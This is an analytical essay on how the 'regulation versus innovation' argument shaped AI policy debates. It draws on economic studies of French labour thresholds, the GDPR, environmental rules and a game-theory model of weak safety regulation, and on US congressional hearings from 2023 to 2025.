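# The "regulation versus innovation" argument in AI policy and its effect on which safety questions were asked

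## What the innovation argument says and where it came from

Since 2023, lawmakers in the United States and Europe have debated what to require of the companies that build artificial intelligence (AI). Their proposals include safety tests before release, accident reports, and explanations for people who lose a job or a loan because of an automated decision. The innovation argument is the recurring objection that regulating AI slows useful invention, so legislators should judge each rule first by how much it slows invention. Journalists and politicians usually call the dispute "regulation versus innovation".

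Whether or not the innovation argument is true, it affects which questions a debate covers. A committee that spends its time on what a testing rule would cost has less time to discuss what the tests should look for.

### Five claims and a ranking

People who make the innovation argument are usually making several claims at once, and a listener can accept some and reject others.

| Claim | Evidence that would bear on it | Value judgement that remains |
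| --- | --- | --- |
| Rules cost time and money | Compliance costs (staff, audits, paperwork, delay) at firms under a rule and at similar firms outside it | How much cost a given protection is worth |
| The cost falls hardest on small firms | Cost as a share of revenue; how many firms enter or leave the market | Whether a small firm with a risky product deserves relief |
| Lost invention harms the public | Products that firms delayed or dropped, and who would have used them | How to weigh one person's benefit against another's injury |
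| Rivals abroad will gain | Movements of firms, money and research after a rule | How much risk at home a national lead justifies |
| Existing law is enough | What courts and agencies have done about harm from AI | How much harm counts as "enough" to act on |

The first, second and fourth claims are empirical, and economists have studied versions of them (their results are in "What studies show about rules and innovation"). The small-firm claim rests on arithmetic. If an audit costs $500,000 for any firm, a start-up with $10 million in revenue spends 5% of its revenue on the audit, and a company with $100 billion spends 0.0005%. But lawmakers can exempt small firms or make the duty grow with the size of the system, so whether the claim holds depends on the bill.

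The third claim is harder to test because it concerns products that were never made. Its best-known defender is Adam Thierer, an American policy analyst who was at the free-market Mercatus Center when he wrote *Permissionless Innovation* (2014). He built the case on opportunity cost, meaning the benefits that people forgo when they make a choice, and used the internet as his example. US rules barred commercial use of the internet until 1989, and a 1982 handbook at MIT warned students that sending electronic mail for profit over ARPAnet, the internet's forerunner, was illegal. In his view, the officials behind those rules probably meant well but could not imagine the online shops, search engines and blogs that would follow once the restrictions were lifted. He also denied that he was trying to protect corporate profits, arguing that a bad rule hurts the citizens and consumers who never get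 the product. The internet example is good evidence that a ban can deprive people of large benefits without anyone noticing at the time, but it is weaker evidence about a rule that lets a product go on sale after a test.

A decade later, Thierer (2024) also made the last two claims in *White House Overreach on AI*, his written testimony to a House subcommittee. He pointed out that 18 of the world's 25 largest digital companies were American and that it was hard to name any from Europe, and he credited the light American rules of the 1990s. The count fits this explanation, but a count at a single date can't distinguish it from others, such as deeper capital markets. On existing law, Thierer listed product recalls, civil rights statutes, the ban on unfair and deceptive practices, and the courts. There were already 436 federal departments, and he wanted Congress to give them a chance before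 it added another. Evidence can show whether those bodies have the powers, but not whether what they do is "enough".

The five claims also do not establish that legislators should ask first how much regulation would slow innovation. A legislator could believe all five and still want to know first who might get hurt. Putting the slowdown first means ranking one kind of loss above another, and no study of compliance costs can determine that ranking.

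### From electronic commerce to AI

An earlier version of this ranking appears in the *Framework for Global Electronic Commerce*, which the Clinton White House published in July 1997. Officials expected online trade to reach tens of billions of dollars by the turn of the century, and they feared that governments would stifle it. They worried about measures such as taxes, control over technical standards and licensing requirements, and wrote that they wanted to prevent these before they became established. The first principle in the official summary was "The Internet should develop as a market driven arena not a regulated industry."

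The officials still accepted government action to protect privacy and intellectual property, prevent fraud, ensure competition and help settle disputes. For electronic payments, they advised monitoring experiments case by case and conceded that self-regulation might not be enough in the long run. Their goals did not include preventing physical danger. That is unsurprising for a policy on online shops, but it matters when people apply the policy to AI, as Thierer did when he urged a new congressional task force to build on the 1997 framework.

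Thierer's book named this default "permissionless innovation" and contrasted it with the "precautionary principle". The two differ on what he called "the permission question", which is whether inventors must get public officials' approval before they develop and release something new. Under permissionless innovation the answer is normally no. People may experiment unless someone makes a compelling case that the invention will bring serious harm, and society deals with any problems later. Under the precautionary principle, as Thierer defined it, officials should hold an invention back until its developers prove that it will do no harm. This shifts the burden of proof from those who want a rule to those who want to build.

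Few people on either side hold quite the position that their opponents describe. Thierer said as much in a talk, published by the Technology Liberation Front as *Does permissionless innovation even mean anything* (2017). He explained that advocates of permissionless innovation rarely want to abolish any law or agency, and often mean little more than "don't rush to regulate". Precaution also takes many forms, and European law contains one of the milder ones. The Food Packaging Forum's *Companies attempt to paralyze precautionary legislation in the name of innovation* traces it to Article 191 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which lets authorities take precautions when something may be hazardous but the risk cannot yet be determined with sufficient certainty. Regulators acting under that provision do not have to demand proof that a product is harmless, which hardly any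 product could meet.

The substantive disagreement is about whether problems can be left until later. Trial and error works well when harm is small, visible and reversible, because people can learn from each mistake without suffering too much damage, but it works badly when the first serious mistake is also a very large one. Waiting can also make a technology harder to change. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) quotes the political theorist Langdon Winner, who held that people have by far the most freedom to shape a technology when they first introduce it, before investment, equipment and habits become fixed. A defender of permissionless innovation can reply that early rules also become hard to change, and that regulators know least at the start.

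In Europe, companies turned the argument into a proposed principle for lawmaking. In October 2013 the European Risk Forum, a think tank in Brussels, proposed an "innovation principle", and twelve chief executives wrote to the EU's leaders in support. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Looking for real transparency* (2013), an open letter from a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, quotes the executives as saying that Europe was replacing a balance of precaution and proportion with "a simple reliance on the precautionary principle". The World Economic Forum's *Does Europe dare to innovate?* (2014) names the chemicals company BASF among the twelve firms and puts their combined research budget at €21 billion a year. It lists the European Commission's reluctance to decide on green biotechnology products as the main grievance.

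What they asked for was modest on its face. Whenever officials considered *precautionary* legislation, they should take full account of its effect on innovation. In the wording that Encompass' *The Innovation Principle* attributes to the forum, the adjective has gone, and the duty covers any legislation at all. By 2018 the principle had appeared in EU strategy papers but not in law, according to GMWatch's *Big business circles EU's consumer protections*, a campaigners' page, and members of the European Parliament were about to vote on a draft that would write it into the rules of Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Innovation principle trap* (2018) objected that nobody had defined "innovation", so any company could easily claim that a rule would harm it. That seems right to me as a point about drafting, but it

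 leaves the modest version standing, since an official who counts the costs of a rule ought to count lost inventions among them. The trouble starts if the count turns into a veto.

In November 2020, the US Office of Management and Budget, which supervises federal agencies for the president, applied similar language to AI itself. In a memo quoted by FEDweek's *Federal Manager's Daily Report*, it told agencies to avoid actions that "needlessly hamper AI innovation and growth". The effect of that instruction depends largely on who decides what counts as needless. The office also allowed narrow, evidence-based rules against specific, identifiable risks, and asked agencies to protect privacy and civil liberties. Brookings' *New White House guidance downplays important AI harms* found the guidance reasoned and its understanding of AI nuanced, but saw real cause for concern about its long-term effect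 on regulation.

The British government's white paper of March 2023, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, set out five principles (safety, transparency, fairness, accountability, and a way to contest decisions) and left existing regulators to apply them in their own fields, at first without a new legal duty to do so. The government created no AI regulator and made the claim that existing law is enough, or nearly enough, the basis of national policy. Lord Holmes of Richmond, who introduced a bill on AI regulation in the House of Lords the same year, calls the choice between innovation and regulation a "false dichotomy" in *‘Complete nonsense’ to choose between AI innovation and regulation* (Hogg, 2025), and maintains that rules of the right size are good for innovators and investors too.

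### How an argument can choose the question

Framing means selecting some aspects of an issue and making them prominent, so that a certain problem, cause and remedy seem natural. *Framing*, by the communication scholar Robert Entman (1993), gives the standard account, in which frames define a problem, identify its cause, pass a moral judgement and suggest a remedy. One sentence can do several of these things. When US Vice President JD Vance declared in February 2025 that "The AI future will not be won by hand-wringing about safety", as Hogg reports, he defined the problem as a race, identified worry as the cause of losing it, and passed a moral judgement on that worry by calling it "hand-wringing". His next sentence gave the remedy, which was to build.

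Entman's best evidence that wording matters is an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. They asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600. The first programme was preferred to a gamble by 72% of people when it was described as saving 200 for certain, but by 22% when it was described as leaving 400 to die. Attention to one aspect of an issue draws attention away from others, so what a frame omits can matter as much as what it includes. But Entman also warned that finding a frame in a text does not show that it influenced anybody, since readers bring beliefs of their own. Vance's sentence shows how he framed AI policy, but not whether it changed any listener's mind.

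Agenda-setting is influence over which questions come up for decision, rather than over how people decide them. The political scientist E. E. Schattschneider thought it the greater power. In *Intensity, Visibility, Direction and Scope* (1957), he wrote that "the definition of the alternatives is the choice of conflicts", and that the choice of conflicts allocates power. For example, a committee could argue for months and then decide between one national AI law and fifty state laws without ever voting on whether a company must test its chatbot with teenagers before release.

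*The Displacement of Conflicts* (Schattschneider, 1960) explains why replacing one dispute with another can be worth more than winning the original. Each dispute divides the public differently, so people who were allies in one can be opponents in the next. A safety researcher and a worried parent are allies if the dispute over AI is between companies and the people their products might injure, but the parent may side with the companies if it is between America and China. Displacement, in this sense, means that one question takes the place of another in a hearing, bill or negotiation.

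Some questions never reach a hearing. In *Decisions and Nondecisions*, Bachrach and Baratz (1963) called the practice of confining decisions to "safe" issues through dominant values, myths and procedures "nondecision-making". They took an example from a study of a small American town, where school administrators kept quiet about their grievances because they knew the values of the town's leaders and the town's habit of deciding everything unanimously. An AI case would be a state legislator who drafts a bill on accident reports but never files it, expecting colleagues to call it anti-innovation, so that no roll call records the issue. Bachrach and Baratz argued that a researcher can still observe the grievance and the pressures that keep it down, though in practice this takes interviews or private papers, since silence alone doesn't prove that a grievance was suppressed.

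Winner's account of the mechanical tomato harvester shows how a label can change what a debate is about. In Leach's retelling, researchers at the University of California developed the machine in the 1950s. It was expensive to buy and cheap to run, which suited large farms, and an estimated 32,000 jobs in the tomato industry disappeared as it spread. An organisation representing farm workers sued university officials for spending tax money on a technology that it said benefited a few private interests at the expense of workers, small farmers, consumers and rural California. Many people saw the critics as "antitechnology" or "antiprogress". The critics had asked who should gain from publicly funded research, but the label turned the dispute into one about whether machines are good. Winner's case does not establish how much the label contributed to the outcome, since large growers had strong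 reasons to want the harvester anyway.

In the Emotional AI Lab's *Hostile Discourse in AI Governing Philosophies*, Gilad Rosner and Vian Bakir complain that some policymakers present precaution in AI policy as luddism. They use the EU's draft AI rules as a counterexample. The draft banned certain uses outright but relied on voluntary codes and transparency for many others, and a believer in permissionless innovation could accept those tools.

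The debate could start from other questions. Liability, a legal duty to pay for harm one has caused, focuses the debate on the injured person and who should bear the loss. Under licensing, a developer needs an authority's permission before building or releasing a system, so the question becomes what the developer must show to get it. A public-interest framing starts with who benefits from AI, who is made worse off and who decides.

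### Telling displacement from ordinary disagreement

When a safety proposal fails after a speech about innovation, the speech did not necessarily cause the failure. Asking four questions makes a mistaken inference less likely.

1. **Which question came first?** The title of a hearing, the opening statements or the first draft of a bill will usually settle this.
2. **What did the innovation argument change?** The evidence is a difference in the text, the vote or the questions that members asked after someone raised it. A speech that altered nothing is only a speech.
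3. **What dropped out?** A duty may disappear, or shrink to a study, or move to another body. Sometimes a question goes away because somebody has answered it, and that is not displacement.
4. **What else could explain the change?** Elections, court rulings, tight budgets and plain bad drafting all kill provisions. So do objections from people with no stake in the industry.

The fourth question most often leaves a case open, because politicians give the reasons that sound best and may have others. Displacing a question is not in itself a fault. Schattschneider thought that a political system that tried to exploit every tension in the community "would be blown to bits", so some questions always have to give way. Advocates of safety rules displace questions too. An afternoon spent on whether AI could escape human control leaves less time to discuss biased hiring software, or the medicines that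 a slower industry might deliver late.

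## What studies show about rules and innovation

### French firms that stop at 49 employees

In France, a company that reaches 50 employees must set up a works council with a budget of at least 0.3% of payroll, form a health and safety committee and appoint a union representative. A company with 49 employees has none of these duties, so the threshold gives economists something close to an experiment. Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen studied it in *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation*, using tax and patent records for 182,347 firms from 1994 to 2007.

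In the French data, the share of firms with a patent rises almost linearly with size until it dips just below 50 employees. The dip could have other causes, so the three economists also looked at how exporters responded when foreign demand for their products grew. A 10% larger market normally led to about 1.1% more patents. The response fell sharply among firms with 45 to 49 employees, which is consistent with owners not wanting to take on the extra duties that begin at 50.

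Aghion and colleagues use a model to extend the findings from firms near the threshold to the whole economy. They treat the duties as a tax, τ, on the profits of every firm above the threshold. Patenting rises less steeply with firm size above 50 employees than below, and in the model the ratio of the slope above to the slope below equals (1 − τ)^(1/(η − 1)), where η describes how fast research gets more expensive as a firm does more of it. The measured ratio is 0.949. With η at 1.5, a value from earlier research, the exponent is 2 and τ is about 2.6%. In the model, a tax of that size lowers innovation by 5.7% and annual growth from 1.7% to 1.6%.

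The 5.7% loss estimate is much less certain than the dip. The loss ranges from 1% to 10.5% across the middle half of the plausible values for τ, and raising η to 2 reduces it to 2.9%. The losses were confined to incremental patents. Radical patents, which the economists identified by later citations or by the novelty of the text, did not fall, perhaps because a firm that is going to cross the threshold anyway has reason to grow well past it. This finding counts against the fear that rules will deprive society of breakthroughs. The calculation also leaves out any benefits to employees from the works councils and safety committees.

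### One cost, two firms and a threshold

The usual remedy for the burden on small firms is to exempt them, and the French dip shows what an exemption can do. In an example with invented numbers, a rule costs each company it covers $400,000 a year, regardless of size, and two companies each spend a tenth of their revenue on research.

| | Small firm | Large firm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Revenue | $8 million | $8 billion |
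| Research budget | $800,000 | $800 million |
| Compliance cost if everyone must comply | $400,000 | $400,000 |
| That cost as a share of the research budget | 50% | 0.05% |
| Compliance cost with an exemption below $10 million in revenue | $0 | $400,000 |

The exemption solves the small firm's problem only until the firm outgrows it. Suppose the firm's revenue is $9.5 million and a new product would add $1 million in revenue, including $300,000 in profit. If every firm has to comply, this one already pays the compliance cost, so the launch is worth the full $300,000. Under the exemption, the launch raises revenue to $10.5 million and triggers the $400,000 cost. The firm would be $100,000 worse off, so it shelves the product.

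With a higher revenue threshold, the added cost of crossing it matters little. If the threshold were $500 million, a firm earning $495 million that could add a product with $3 million in profit would still keep $2.6 million after paying for compliance. Recent American proposals set high thresholds. A federal discussion draft covers frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that many American bills also use a compute threshold. A company crosses a compute threshold by training a bigger model, so any incentive to stay below it would directly affect research.

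### Apps and venture capital after the GDPR

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect in May 2018. It resembles AI law more closely than French labour rules do, because it applies to digital products and to companies worldwide. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from mid-2016 to late 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared around the time the law took effect, and the number of new apps fell by 47.2%.

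The apps that vanished had about 3% of total usage, so few people missed them. The apps that never appeared are a bigger loss, because developers cannot tell in advance which ones will succeed. The number of new apps that reached 100,000 installations fell by 40%, nearly as much as the total number of new apps. Assuming that the missing apps were a random draw, the economists estimated from these figures that consumers would lose, in the long run, about a third of the benefit they get from apps. The share of new apps requesting at least one privacy-sensitive permission also fell, from roughly 50% to 44%, though part of that drop continued an earlier trend.

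Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) instead attributed the exits to Google's removal of outdated apps. Google announced in December 2017 that apps would have to meet a minimum technical standard, and in 2018 it carried out its first large-scale removal of outdated apps in ten years. More than 116,000 apps disappeared in a single day in late March, well before the law applied. Apple had always removed old apps, and its store shrank by only about a tenth over the following quarters.

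Janßen and colleagues had no control group to separate the GDPR's effect from that of Google's own app removals. In the year after the law took effect, 42.1% of apps by EU developers exited, compared with 37.7% to 50% of apps by developers in six countries outside the EU, including India and Japan. They took this to mean that the law reached far beyond Europe, but a worldwide removal of apps by Google would produce the same numbers. They also found that apps requesting sensitive permissions exited at nearly twice the rate of others. That fits the GDPR, but Google was also removing apps that handled sensitive data without a privacy policy.

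The fall in new apps is harder to attribute to other causes. Entry also halved on Apple's store, which Google's purge did not affect. In a survey of 650 German developers, one in seven said they had withdrawn an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven said they had decided not to launch an app they had already developed. Entry had started to decline on both platforms before May 2018, possibly because developers anticipated the GDPR or because the app market was maturing. The GDPR probably reduced the number of new apps, but nobody has established by how much.

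Venture capital allows a cleaner comparison because American start-ups can serve as a rough control group. *Privacy Regulation and Transatlantic Venture Investment* (2025), published by the National Bureau of Economic Research, summarises a study by Jian Jia and three co-authors of 97,717 deals from 2014 to 2019. After the GDPR took effect, EU deals led by American investors fell by 21% relative to deals in the United States, and the money invested fell by 13%, or about $1.6 billion a year. Data-related start-ups and firms raising money for the first time lost the most. But deals by European investors showed no statistically significant fall, and the fall in American-led deals eased over time. Many American investors also kept investing as junior partners to Europeans who knew the rules. The decline seems to reflect investors' unfamiliarity with the law, and much of it seems to fade as they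 learn the rules.

### Rules that redirect invention

The main evidence that regulation can encourage innovation comes from environmental rules. In 1995 Michael Porter and Claas van der Linde argued that well-designed environmental rules lead firms to inventions that recover part of the cost of compliance, or even more than all of it. Economists have since distinguished a weak version of this idea, that rules induce some invention, from a strong version, that firms end up better off overall. One objection to the strong version is that firms should make profitable improvements without being required to by law. *Does EU Regulation Stifle Innovation?* (Tomić and Dragičević, 2026) reports some empirical support for the weak version and continuing dispute over the strong one.

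Antoine Dechezleprêtre and Misato Sato reviewed the evidence in 2017 and concluded that environmental rules generally have small effects on competitiveness and can induce innovation in cleaner technologies, according to Abiri's summary in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025). Carbon pricing, for example, moved patenting from combustion engines towards clean technology. When inventors switch fields, a study of a single regulated product can count the loss in the old field but miss the gain in the new one.

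It is less clear that AI rules would work this way. A carbon price rewards any invention that lowers emissions, which engineers can measure. Nobody has a comparable measure of the risk that a chatbot will harm a teenager or that a model will help someone make a weapon. Requiring companies to write risk reports may improve the reports without making products safer. Requiring them to pass a demanding test is closer to the environmental case, if the test measures the right thing.

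Tomić and Dragičević compared patenting before and after the GDPR, the European Green Deal and the AI Act, using 4.7 million applications to the European Patent Office. European patenting did not fall in absolute terms after any of the three, and in green technology and AI it grew faster than American patenting. The number of privacy patents fell relative to other countries, but the number of high-quality ones rose. They separately calculated that strict regulation accounted for only about 2% of the gap between the EU and the United States in research spending as a share of the economy.

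These results count against the claim that EU law has severely reduced European invention. They are weaker evidence about the AI Act itself. Legislators adopted it in 2024 and have since postponed some of its main duties (see "The EU AI Act"), so the patents mostly reflect what companies expected from the law. The EU also put money into the same fields, including €43 billion under the Chips Act, and subsidies can hide a rule's harmful effects. Even if patenting rose, it might have risen faster without the law.

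Investment totals are an even less reliable guide. *Do AI Activity Indices Really Measure AI Activity?* (2026) puts very large deals at about 73% of the value of global AI investment. One data centre or fundraising round by a leading lab can therefore hide any effect of a law on start-ups, and politicians' comparisons of total AI investment between continents mostly reflect a few deals.

### How analysts have priced AI bills

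Legislators usually vote before anyone can measure a law's effects, so they rely on forecasts. Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a free-market think tank, has produced several for AI bills. *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (Rinehart, 2025) begins with California's official assessment of two privacy rules. One requires businesses to assess the risks of processing personal data, and the other lets people opt out of automated decisions on matters such as loans and jobs.

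To estimate the cost of the risk assessments, the state's economists multiplied 120 hours of work by an hourly wage of $56.40, which gives $6,768 per business. They then calculated first-year totals for a quarter, half and all of the 52,326 businesses under California's privacy law. The three totals average $207 million, and the economists expected each later year to cost between $31 million and $62 million.

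Rinehart converts this into a ten-year cost of $4 billion to $7 billion in today's money, which does not follow from the inputs. The first year plus nine more at the top of the range total $765 million before discounting. His totals match the result of adding up all ten years and then multiplying the sum by 9.16, the present value of $1 a year for ten years at his 2% discount rate. That would count the whole decade's costs about nine times. The same multiplication reproduces his estimate of $18 billion to $28 billion for the automated-decision rule, for which the official inputs give roughly $2 billion to $3 billion.

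Some of his complaints about official estimates are fair. A small business may have to hire a consultant, which would raise the first-year cost from $6,768 to $17,760 at the $148 an hour he found for cybersecurity contractors. Official forecasts of paperwork have also been far off in both directions. Congress's auditors found one that was as much as $270 million too low and another more than 12 million hours too high.

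Rinehart prompted ChatGPT, Claude and Grok to act as compliance officers and estimate how many hours compliance would take. For the risk assessments, Claude and Grok gave 400 to 580 hours in the first year, against the official 120, and ChatGPT gave 90 to 250. For a federal reporting rule on advanced models, Claude's answer was more than three times the official figure, while ChatGPT's was below it. Rinehart calls the estimates "heroic" and offers them as a gut check. They are no more than that, because he did not compare them with any real company's recorded hours. Two chatbots may also agree simply because they learned from the same web pages.

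The method has nevertheless been used in arguments over particular bills. AEI's *The hidden price tag of California's AI oversight bill* uses four language models to estimate that one bill would cost each firm $2 million to $6 million over a decade, and the whole economy anywhere from billions to low trillions of dollars. Rinehart cited his earlier results again in AEI's *Why New York's new AI legislation is problematic* and acknowledged that the models' figures were often similar to the official ones.

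Business groups have made larger claims about jobs. Crenshaw and Richards (2025), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, scaled up a projection that Colorado's AI law would reduce employment in the state by 40,000 jobs and output by $7 billion by 2030. They calculated that the country could lose up to 713,000 jobs if similar rules everywhere cut productivity by 1%. That figure depends almost entirely on the assumed 1%, because the economic model calculates the effects of lower productivity and cannot show that the law would lower it. They also report that a third of small businesses say they would scale back their use of AI under rules like those in Colorado and California. Most owners had probably not read the rules, and they were describing what they intended to do, so their answers deserve less weight than the German developers' reports of what they had done.

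### A weak safety rule that makes products less safe

All these estimates treat a rule as a cost to one company, but AI products usually pass through at least two: a developer that builds a general-purpose model and a specialist that adapts it for, say, medical advice. In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) used game theory to work out how rules affect both companies. A regulator first announces minimum safety levels for one or both. The two companies then agree how to share revenue, the developer makes the model as safe as it chooses, and the specialist improves its safety further. If either company walks away, neither earns anything.

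In the simplest version, safety is the only thing that varies. Write β₀ for the safety level that the developer reaches and β₁ for the final level. Revenue is r × β₁, of which the developer gets a share δ, and the cost to each company grows with the square of the safety it adds:

- Developer's gain = δrβ₁ − c₀β₀²
- Specialist's gain = (1 − δ)rβ₁ − c₁(β₁ − β₀)²

The next table uses invented numbers to show the mechanism. In it, r is 4, both cost constants (c₀ and c₁) are 1, and the revenue split is fixed at equal shares.

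| Rule | Developer's safety level | Final safety level | Developer's gain | Specialist's gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Minimum of 1.6 for the specialist only | 0 | 1.6 | 3.2 | 0.64 |
| Minimum of 1.2 for the developer and 2.4 for the specialist | 1.2 | 2.4 | 3.36 | 3.36 |

Without a rule, any safety the developer adds makes the final product safer and brings in revenue. If the law requires the specialist to reach 1.6 regardless of what the developer does, the developer can add nothing and leave the specialist to pay for all of it. The product then ends up less safe than it was without the rule. With these numbers, a minimum below 1.5 has no effect, one between 1.5 and 2 lowers safety, and one above 2 raises it.

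Rules on both companies prevent the developer from leaving safety to the specialist. Without rules, both companies invest too little in safety because each bears the full cost of the safety it adds but receives only half of the resulting revenue. Requiring both to do more can therefore increase both companies' profits. Laufer and colleagues show that rules on the specialist alone can backfire across a wide range of settings, provided that the developer would have invested something in safety anyway and the specialist was making a profit. In a fuller version of the model, where the companies also choose how well the product performs, suitable minimum requirements for both companies can raise both safety and performance.

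The model assumes that customers notice safety and pay for it, so it applies better to a medical chatbot than to dangers facing people who never bought the product. It also contains no data on real firms. Still, it gives a reason to doubt the popular compromise of regulating the uses of AI but not the underlying AI models. A legislator who chooses this compromise to protect innovation may get a less safe product and put the cost on the smaller company.

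### Bradford's "false choice" and Abiri's "Regulation Sacrifice"

In *The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation* (2024), the legal scholar Anu Bradford argues that countries don't have to choose between the two. She attributes Europe's shortage of large technology companies to deeper causes than strict digital law, such as shallower capital markets. Others cite the shortage as proof that such law hinders innovation, and fear of losing a technological contest with China makes their argument more persuasive. If Bradford is right, repealing Europe's digital laws would not close the gap, and the United States could adopt similar laws without losing what made its companies successful.

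The 2% estimate by Tomić and Dragičević supports this, but it comes from comparing countries by how strict their rules are. Aghion and colleagues avoided such comparisons because strictness goes along with too many other national differences. Bradford's argument also concerns the gap between two continents, and it could be true even if the GDPR kept thousands of useful apps off the market.

Other writers have addressed the theme with less evidence. Eguiluz, Laukyte and colleagues (2025), in *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights, Is It Innovation*, note that the risk of a fatal crash per departure fell from 1 in 25,000 in 1959 to 1 in 29 million as aviation rules grew stricter, but aircraft improved over those decades for many reasons. The paper also counts only responsible innovation as innovation, which removes the conflict with regulation by definition. Herbosch,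 in *Beyond the False Dichotomy*, is more practical. He finds both the AI Act and a ban on state AI laws inadequate, and recommends narrow duties, such as keeping good documentation, that he argues would add much safety at little cost. His case rests on legal analysis, and nobody has yet measured what these duties would cost.

Abiri challenges the national-security version of the innovation argument, which members of Congress heard repeatedly ("Hearings in Congress, 2023 to 2025"). He calls it the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that every month of extra speed helps a nation's security more than reducing any risk through oversight would. He argues that this belief depends on three premises.

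Speed is worth a sacrifice only if the country that gets ahead stays ahead. Abiri argues that AI capabilities spread too fast for a lead to last, and notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. One serious counterargument is that a lead of a few months could be decisive if the leader uses its AI to speed up further AI research, though that would also make a rushed mistake more harmful.

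Dropping safety rules is worth it only if it speeds up invention a good deal and does little harm. Abiri says that clear rules often help companies by reducing uncertainty, and that investment flows towards regulated markets. The claim about investment is too strong, since American venture investors pulled back from the EU after the GDPR. But the measured costs of rules vary widely and often fade, so a government can't assume that removing a given rule will speed up invention much.

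**A net gain in security.** The case for deregulating to win the AI race assumes that the race will leave the country safer. Abiri argues that deregulation would leave it more exposed to disinformation and cyberattacks in the near term, to biological weapons in the medium term, and eventually to systems that nobody controls. One country's restraint does not stop its rivals from building the same things, but safeguards such as screening orders for synthetic DNA protect a country whoever is ahead. This seems the most convincing of the three replies, though it applies only to laws that reduce such dangers.

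### From other industries to AI

The evidence applies better to some AI laws than to others. Like the GDPR, California's rules on risk assessment could apply to tens of thousands of ordinary businesses, so they could plausibly lead to a fixed cost, fewer new products and a period of confusion. Laws on frontier models cover a handful of very large companies, for which a few hundred hours of paperwork is negligible. Delay matters more to them, but neither the French study nor the app study measured it. A rule that held back a new model for six months could be expensive even if complying with it cost almost nothing.

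Nearly all of these studies also measure only how rules affect innovation, not the harm they prevent. In one paper, the libertarian Cato Institute urges lawmakers to weigh the opportunity costs of state and local AI rules. Economists have found prevented accidents no easier to count than apps that nobody built, since neither can be observed.

Better data will help with the broad laws, because thousands of firms will fall on either side of their thresholds. It will help much less with frontier models. The US Commerce Department expected its proposed reporting rule for advanced AI to cover between zero and 15 companies. Even with data on 182,347 firms, Aghion and his colleagues could not say whether the loss was nearer 1% or 10%.

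## Hearings in Congress, 2023 to 2025

Members of Congress had little of this evidence when they debated AI. At a House hearing in May 2025, Gabe Evans, a Colorado Republican, asked Sean Heather of the US Chamber of Commerce for data on the cost of a "patchwork", the industry's usual word for differing state laws that a company must follow at once (Hendrix, *Transcript*, 2025). Heather answered that he didn't know of good data and that it was still early for such estimates. Most Republicans on the panel took the cost for granted anyway. Two years earlier, senators had instead started by asking what the rules for AI should be.

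### The "Oversight of AI" hearings, 2023 and 2024

A Senate Judiciary subcommittee held six hearings titled "Oversight of AI" while Democrats controlled the Senate. Three were about general rules, with the subtitles "Rules for Artificial Intelligence", "Principles for Regulation" and "Legislating on Artificial Intelligence". The others covered journalism, election deepfakes and the views of industry insiders. Leach analysed all six, about 15 hours of testimony. She marked passages of one to six lines, grouped them into themes and wrote memos solely on which beliefs about AI the participants shared.

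Leach's appendix shows a more varied group of participants than her text, which describes them as overwhelmingly from the technology industry. The appendix lists 21 witnesses, although her text at one point implies 16. Eight of the 21 worked for technology companies and had no other affiliation. The industry total reaches 13 only if it includes two professors with industry ties, an AI ethics researcher and two people who had left the industry, and some of those five came to criticise the companies. Her account of who was missing is better supported, since nobody on the list spoke for a trade union, a patients' group or tenants.

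The first belief Leach found is that AI will bring enormous benefits. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told senators that its tools might one day help to cure cancer, but that current systems could not. When the subcommittee's chairman, Richard Blumenthal, mentioned cancer at the next hearing, he listed it among AI's "enormously productive uses" without the caveat. At the same hearing, the computer scientist Stuart Russell put the value of human-level AI at $14 quadrillion or more. Leach argues that benefits on this scale make almost any present harm seem worth accepting.

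Participants also treated AI as inevitable. William Dally of the chipmaker Nvidia said that "the AI genie is already out of the bottle", and Senator Cory Booker used the same image. Blumenthal said of a proposed pause in AI development, "I don't think it's going to happen." Leach reads this as giving up on any attempt to slow the technology. That may be unfair to Blumenthal, because he went on to compare AI to a gold rush with hardly any law enforcers around, which is an argument for strict rules even if a pause is unlikely.

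The remaining belief ties AI to national values. Senator Chris Coons wanted AI that would strengthen open markets and democracy against the Chinese system, and Rijul Gupta, who ran a deepfake-detection company, warned against copying China's state-driven regulation. Christina Montgomery of IBM asked for "precision regulation", meaning rules for specific uses and "not regulating the technology itself". Under her proposal, a hospital or an employer that uses a model would have most of the duties, and the company that built the model would have few. In the game-theory model by Laufer and colleagues, that arrangement can make the final product less safe.

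Leach sees a contradiction in the industry's case because its witnesses called AI both unstoppable and so fragile that firm rules would stunt it. The two claims can both be true, since AI may be unstoppable worldwide while one country's lead is easy to lose. Dally seems to have meant this when he asked senators to weigh security concerns against "preserving the U.S. lead".

Leach coded the material alone, so nobody checked whether a second reader would have found the same themes. She set out to find beliefs that rest on familiar ideas of progress or on the industry's view of the public interest, and she gives examples but no counts. Her study can't establish how common the three beliefs were, or that they caused any proposal to fail. But every senator she quotes is a Democrat, so these beliefs had supporters on the side asking for rules well before Republicans took control of the committees.

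### What members asked in 2025

The majority party normally sets a hearing's title and chooses most of its witnesses. Republicans held both chambers in 2025, and on 8 May the Senate Commerce Committee met under the title "Winning the AI Race". Its chairman, Ted Cruz, had set the question in the committee's announcement, *Chairman Cruz Announces Full Committee Hearing on May 8th* (2025), which said the hearing would examine how "removing regulatory barriers" could accelerate innovation. That wording left little room to ask whether removing them would have this effect.

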